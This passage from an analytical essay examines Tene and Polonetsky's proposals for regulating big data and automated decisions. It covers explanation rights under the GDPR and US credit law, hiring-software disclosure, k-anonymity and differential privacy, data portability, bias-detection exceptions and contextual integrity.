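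The judgment partly vindicates Tene and Polonetsky, since it separates criteria from algorithms much as they did. But it requires an explanation of the individual case, not just a general list of criteria. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the bad result that led to the refusal when it had reported a good one to CK. The judges placed this duty on the scoring company, not on the phone company that turned her away. That is sensible, because the phone company may know little about a score it buys. It also fits Tene and Polonetsky's rule that whoever draws the conclusion should explain it.

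The judgment's treatment of trade secrets clearly improves on the 2013 proposal, which left unclear who would decide what a company could withhold. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judgment therefore does not allow Austria's general rule against access that would reveal trade secrets.

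However, the right applies only when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. A company could try to avoid it by having a person approve whatever the software recommends. The judges had limited this loophole in the 2023 SCHUFA case, holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Such rights can also be slow to enforce. More than five years after winning in Austria, CK was still in court over a €10 phone contract.

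These rights may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as a way to cut companies' compliance costs. The Commission's draft would let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting personal data, and would make it easier to automate decisions needed for a contract. The member states agreed their position in October 2026. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament should agree its position in February, and can negotiate with the member states only after that. For now the amendments are not law, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment stands.

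### From credit notices to hiring software

Tene and Polonetsky's American model was the notice that lenders send to people they turn down. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that rejects someone because of a credit score must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, usually up to four. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and under its regulations they can't give "you failed to reach the qualifying score" as a reason. These notices already offer more than a general list of criteria, because the lender must identify what counted against the particular applicant.

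The lender still has some freedom in choosing which reasons to give. The official commentary allows it to compare an applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants. Suppose people who barely pass earn $40,000 on average, with four years at their address and three missed payments. Compared with them, the borrower with 44 points falls furthest behind on time at her address, by eight points. If applicants as a whole average $50,000, three years and one missed payment, she falls furthest behind them on income, by 12 points. With only three factors, she would probably hear about both, but with 300 factors and room for four reasons, the choice of comparison could determine whether she learns that the lender has her address history wrong.

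Stewart calls the credit rules one of the most developed systems of explanation in the world, but adds that consumers still can't test whether correcting a disputed item would change the result. Congress has not extended the rules to automated decisions in general, so the states have tried to. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies to give people the main reasons for an adverse decision about things like jobs, loans or housing. People could then correct wrong data and usually appeal to a human. After strong industry opposition, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026, so the 2024 text is better evidence of what lawmakers wanted than of what companies do.

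California's privacy agency finished similar rules in September 2025. From 1 January 2027, companies that use software for significant decisions will have to tell people beforehand and, if asked, explain the software's logic and how they used its result. They may withhold trade secrets, and the rules apply only when the software replaces or nearly replaces human judgement.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law under which employers that use certain hiring software must publish a yearly bias audit and tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the software assesses. The second duty is very close to disclosing decisional criteria. In a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates.

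Wright's team could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A disclosure duty will not deter much if companies can quietly decide that it doesn't apply to them. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

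### The 2017 distinction

In their 2017 paper *Taming the Golem*, Tene and Polonetsky consider a different kind of secrecy and conclude that people object most when a company secretly edits results that look automatic. The year before, former staff had alleged that Facebook's editors kept conservative stories out of its "Trending Topics" box, which many users thought a computer filled. Facebook denied any political bias and published its 28-page editorial guidelines.

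Tene and Polonetsky distinguish two kinds of algorithm. A policy-neutral algorithm gives largely unedited results, such as the most profitable place to open a shop. A policy-directed algorithm is designed to advance a policy, as when a navigation app sends a driver on a longer route to reduce congestion. They want stricter transparency and ethical review for policy-directed algorithms. A company using one would not have to publish its code, but it would have to disclose that it edits the results and, in some cases, which principles it follows. They accept that the two kinds are ends of a spectrum, because people write and adjust every algorithm.

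The distinction makes sense for news and maps, where users can't otherwise know that a company is steering them. It works badly for credit. The lender in the example only predicts who will repay, so its formula would presumably count as policy-neutral. But maximising profit is also a policy, even if nobody at the company thinks of it as one. If the lender noticed that the points for time at an address were excluding reliable young borrowers, and lowered them out of fairness, its formula would become more policy-directed, and it would owe the public more explanation than if it had left the unfair result alone.

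*Taming the Golem* doesn't withdraw the 2013 proposal, and it mentions, with apparent approval, the GDPR's right to know the logic of automated processing. But while the 2013 proposal would have every business that made important decisions about people reveal its factors, the 2017 article's strongest requirements apply only to companies with an agenda, and even they might have to reveal little more than the agenda's existence. An applicant whom a lender rejected for purely commercial reasons would learn less under the 2017 scheme than under the proposal it was meant to develop.

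## The other remedies: obscurity, access to data, categories of harm and context

Disclosure helps an applicant only after a company has made a decision about her. Tene and Polonetsky's other remedies apply earlier or address other harms. The two propose obscuring data so that fewer people can connect it to her, giving her a usable copy of her own data, treating privacy harms separately from other harms, and respecting the context in which she gave the data.

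### Obscuring data

De-identification means altering data so that nobody can readily link them to a particular person. Tene and Polonetsky don't trust it to work alone. In *Big Data for All* they call de-identified data "a temporary state rather than a stable category", and they back a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) test that adds legal promises to the technical safeguards. Under that test, data are exempt from the privacy rules if they are not reasonably identifiable, the company publicly commits not to re-identify them, and it binds anyone who receives them to do the same.

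They had good reason for doubt. In the 1990s Massachusetts released health data on state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, who later ran the study of "arrest" adverts, bought the voter list for Cambridge for $20 and used it to find the governor, William Weld, in the health data. Six people in the city shared his birth date. Three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his postcode, so she could identify his medical records.

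Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed a stronger standard, k-anonymity, in 1998. A data set is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on the details an outsider could look up, such as postcode and age. Publishers usually achieve this by making those details less precise, such as by replacing an age of 33 with "30–40".

Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, show how k-anonymity fails with an invented employee called Marcia. A state publishes a 4-anonymous table in which the four people in Marcia's group have credit scores of 590, 597, 613 and 650. Anyone who knows she is in the group can tell that her credit is mediocre. A credit-advice company then publishes another 4-anonymous table, of its customers, in which the four who match Marcia's age and area have scores of 376, 613, 727 and 815. Only 613 appears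 in both tables, so it must be hers. Each publisher followed the rule but could not control what the other released.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, instead limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

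Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether that person's record was included or what it contained.

A survey method from 1965 meets this definition. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. Either answer is three times as likely from one group as from the other, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a neighbour had cheated could raise that estimate only to 25% after hearing a "yes".

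The researcher still learns the overall rate. If 300 of the 1,000 have cheated, she can expect 225 + 175 = 400 people to say "yes", and can work back from 400 to 300. The coin flips will typically put her estimate off by about 27 people. With a million respondents the error would be under a tenth of a percentage point, so the method suits big data. But the protection weakens each time she asks the same people again with new coin flips. The ratio can reach 9 after two rounds and pass 59,000 after ten, so an organisation that uses differential privacy has to limit the number of questions.

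Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau now use the method. But NIST, the American standards agency, warns that a lack of standards makes sellers' promises hard to compare. In 2025 it published guidelines for evaluating those promises.

Fioretto and colleagues use the example of a smoker to show what differential privacy does not cover. Suppose he joins a study which finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and his insurer raises his premium. Differential privacy has not failed, because the study would have reached the same finding without him. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) gives the example of a smoker who pays more even though he was not yet born when researchers gathered the data in the 1950s. Dwork accepted this limit from the start. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes a passage in which she concedes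 that a bad disclosure can still happen and promises the individual only that "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it".

That is a reasonable definition of privacy, but it does little about the 2013 article's main worry. Target could have used full differential privacy when learning from its baby registries that pregnant women buy unscented lotion, and still applied the finding to a teenager's shopping. The method protects the people whose data a company learns from, but it doesn't stop the company from using what it learned to judge someone else.

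Tene and Polonetsky also praised Snapchat, whose photos were supposed to vanish seconds after the recipient opened them. But a researcher found that people could recover the photos, and the campaign group EPIC then complained to the FTC in 2013, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Snapchat Settlement* (2015). In May 2014 the FTC charged Snapchat with deceiving its users. Recipients could keep photos indefinitely by opening them in other companies' apps, which had millions of downloads, and could find videos unencrypted on their own phones. The FTC also alleged that Snapchat had collected contacts from users' address books without consent, and that poor security had let attackers compile 4.6 million usernames and phone numbers. Snapchat settled and accepted 20 years of independent privacy monitoring.

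Tene and Polonetsky could reply that obscurity never had to be perfect, and that a photo most recipients won't bother to save is still safer than one on a public page. That's fair, but users who believed the promise presumably sent photos they would otherwise have kept to themselves, so a company that advertises weak obscurity as strong may leave its users worse off than if it had offered none.

### Access to data in a usable form

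Giving people access to their data is meant to address an imbalance of knowledge and profit between them and companies. A company that knows its customers well can charge each of them close to the most they would pay, and Tene and Polonetsky compare dealing with such a company to playing poker with an open hand. Europeans already had a right to see their data, but few people asked, and companies typically sent paper copies after weeks or months.

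Tene and Polonetsky propose "featurization", which means giving people their data in a format that software can read, so that developers can build useful apps with it. Their models were two American government initiatives. Blue Button, from 2010, let patients download their health records. Green Button did the same for household energy use, and three large Californian utilities adopted it in January 2012. Because the format was standard, a developer could write one app for the customers of every utility that used it. People who would never read a disclosure might well use an app that cuts their bills, and might then notice what else the company knows about them.

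Tene and Polonetsky stopped short of a right to portability, which lets people move their data to another company. They argued that portability belongs to competition law, that treating data as property could lead to more trade in them and less privacy, and that rivals would benefit from data a company had spent money collecting and organising. The distinction between access and portability is hard to maintain, as they partly admit, because a customer who can download her data in a usable form can upload them somewhere else. A portability right mainly adds a duty on the company to cooperate. Companies with the most data have the most to lose from that duty, and several of them supported the Future of Privacy Forum.

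European lawmakers adopted a right to data portability anyway, and since 2018 the GDPR has let people take their data elsewhere if the company processes that data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. The right covers data that people supply, which regulators interpret to include records of their activity, but not the company's conclusions. A borrower can take her payment history, for example, but not the score a lender calculated from it. The EU's Digital Markets Act has since required the largest platforms to offer continuous transfers, and since September 2025 its Data Act has given owners of connected products, such as cars, access to the data those products generate. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, about half of Europeans had heard of the GDPR right and roughly one in eight said they had used it.

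People move financial data much more often. Britain's biggest banks must share account data with authorised companies if a customer agrees, and this system, called "open banking", passed 15 million user connections in July 2025. American regulators issued a similar rule in October 2024, but a federal court blocked its enforcement a year later while the regulators reconsidered it. Americans still share bank data widely under private arrangements. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that at least 100 million had given outside companies access to their accounts.

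These figures support the theory behind featurization, since people do use their data when an app does the work and they get something for it. They also count against the paper's caution about portability, because many of those apps come from companies that compete with the bank. Tene and Polonetsky's argument doesn't address the drawback that once people can easily hand over a full bank history, a lender or landlord can ask for it, and an applicant who refuses may look as if she has something to hide.

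### Categories of harm

Tene and Polonetsky wanted policymakers to identify the harm before choosing a remedy, because a remedy for one harm can worsen another. Their best example is deleting data on race and sex, which seems to protect privacy but prevents anyone from checking whether a company treats people equally.

The lender with 12 neutral factors shows why. It never used group membership, so deleting that information would not change any of its decisions. But without it, an auditor would see only the overall refusal rate, about 41% if the groups are the same size, and couldn't tell that the lender refused group A four times as often as group B.

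Adding noise can cause a similar problem, making the smallest minorities the hardest to protect. If an auditor used the coin-flip method to ask applicants whether the lender had refused them, her estimate would typically be off by less than one percentage point for a group of 10,000 people, but by almost nine points for a group of 100.

American law has had this conflict for decades. Mortgage lenders must collect data on race and sex, but for most other consumer loans the rules generally forbid lenders to ask, so regulators have had to guess those borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses.

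The EU recently loosened its own restrictions. The GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, process such data when they needed it to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July, extends this exception to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. Its preamble calls bias detection "a substantial public interest".

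The European Commission had wanted to allow these checks whenever necessary. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and Parliament raised the standard to "strictly necessary". The company must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

The new article, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu as *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, also bars other parties from accessing the data. Read strictly, that could exclude an independent auditor. The deletion rule may also cause problems, because bias can return when a company retrains its software, and the company would then have to collect the data again.

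The article also says that extending the exception doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias. Another part of the AI Act does require this of providers of high-risk systems, but for hiring software the duty now starts only in December 2027. A bank that buys its scoring software may therefore test it for ethnic bias under the exception but doesn't have to. Tene and Polonetsky were right about the conflict between privacy and fairness, and Europe has partly accepted their point, but permission to test will do little for applicants at companies that don't want to know whether their software is biased.

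### Context and changes of use

The remaining remedy draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in the way people expect in a given setting. These expectations, or norms, cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient tells her doctor in confidence about an inherited disease so that she can be treated. The doctor respects the norms by telling a specialist but breaks them by telling the patient's employer, even though the information is the same.

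Tene and Polonetsky give the similar example of genetic data, which can be valuable in medicine but which employers should not use in hiring. This case is easy because a 2008 federal law already stopped most American employers from doing so. The theory gives less guidance where customs are new or people disagree about them. Shoppers expect a shop to use sales records to restock its shelves, but in 2012 there was no settled custom about whether it could use the same records to predict a pregnancy.

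For changes of this kind, Tene and Polonetsky prefer that an organisation notify people and let them opt out. It would need their express consent only for a radical change of use. One objection is that the organisation decides whether a change is radical, and a company that expects to profit from the change will seldom decide that it is.

Tene and Polonetsky accept this because they think people judge new uses by what they are used to. *Big Data for All* argues that if Facebook had waited for users to opt in to its News Feed in 2006, it might never have become the site people later enjoyed. Few people would have agreed in advance to let Google's cars map their Wi-Fi networks, but Tene and Polonetsky doubt that many opted out once they could.

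Tene and Polonetsky's own footnotes weaken both examples. Users were so angry about News Feed that Facebook withdrew it and relaunched it with adjustments. Google's cars had also captured the content of unencrypted traffic, which regulators were still investigating. Tene and Polonetsky treat Google's two practices as separate, but both began with Google deciding for itself what it could collect.

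Tene and Polonetsky also point to organ donation to show how much the default matters. In Austria, where people are donors unless they opt out, 99.9% counted as willing, compared with 12% in Germany, where they had to opt in. But according to the same source, Austria had 20.6 transplants from deceased donors per million people, while the United States, an opt-in country, had 26.3. A default can produce high rates of recorded consent, so a low opt-out rate for a new use of data may only mean that few people noticed it.

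Opting out also takes skill. Carter (2024), in *The Optimal Opt-In Option*, warns that opt-out systems endanger people with less "digital literacy". These people are presumably also less likely to understand a notice about a new use.

The GDPR has a better answer to who judges. A company that wants to reuse data without fresh consent generally has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect people and what safeguards it has. The company still judges first, but a regulator can overrule it and fine it.

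American states have mostly chosen something closer to Tene and Polonetsky's scheme, with an opt-out for ordinary data and, in many states, a consent requirement for sensitive data. California will at least make opting out easier from January 2027, when browsers must offer a setting that lets people tell every website they visit not to sell or share their data. People will still have to find the setting and turn it on.
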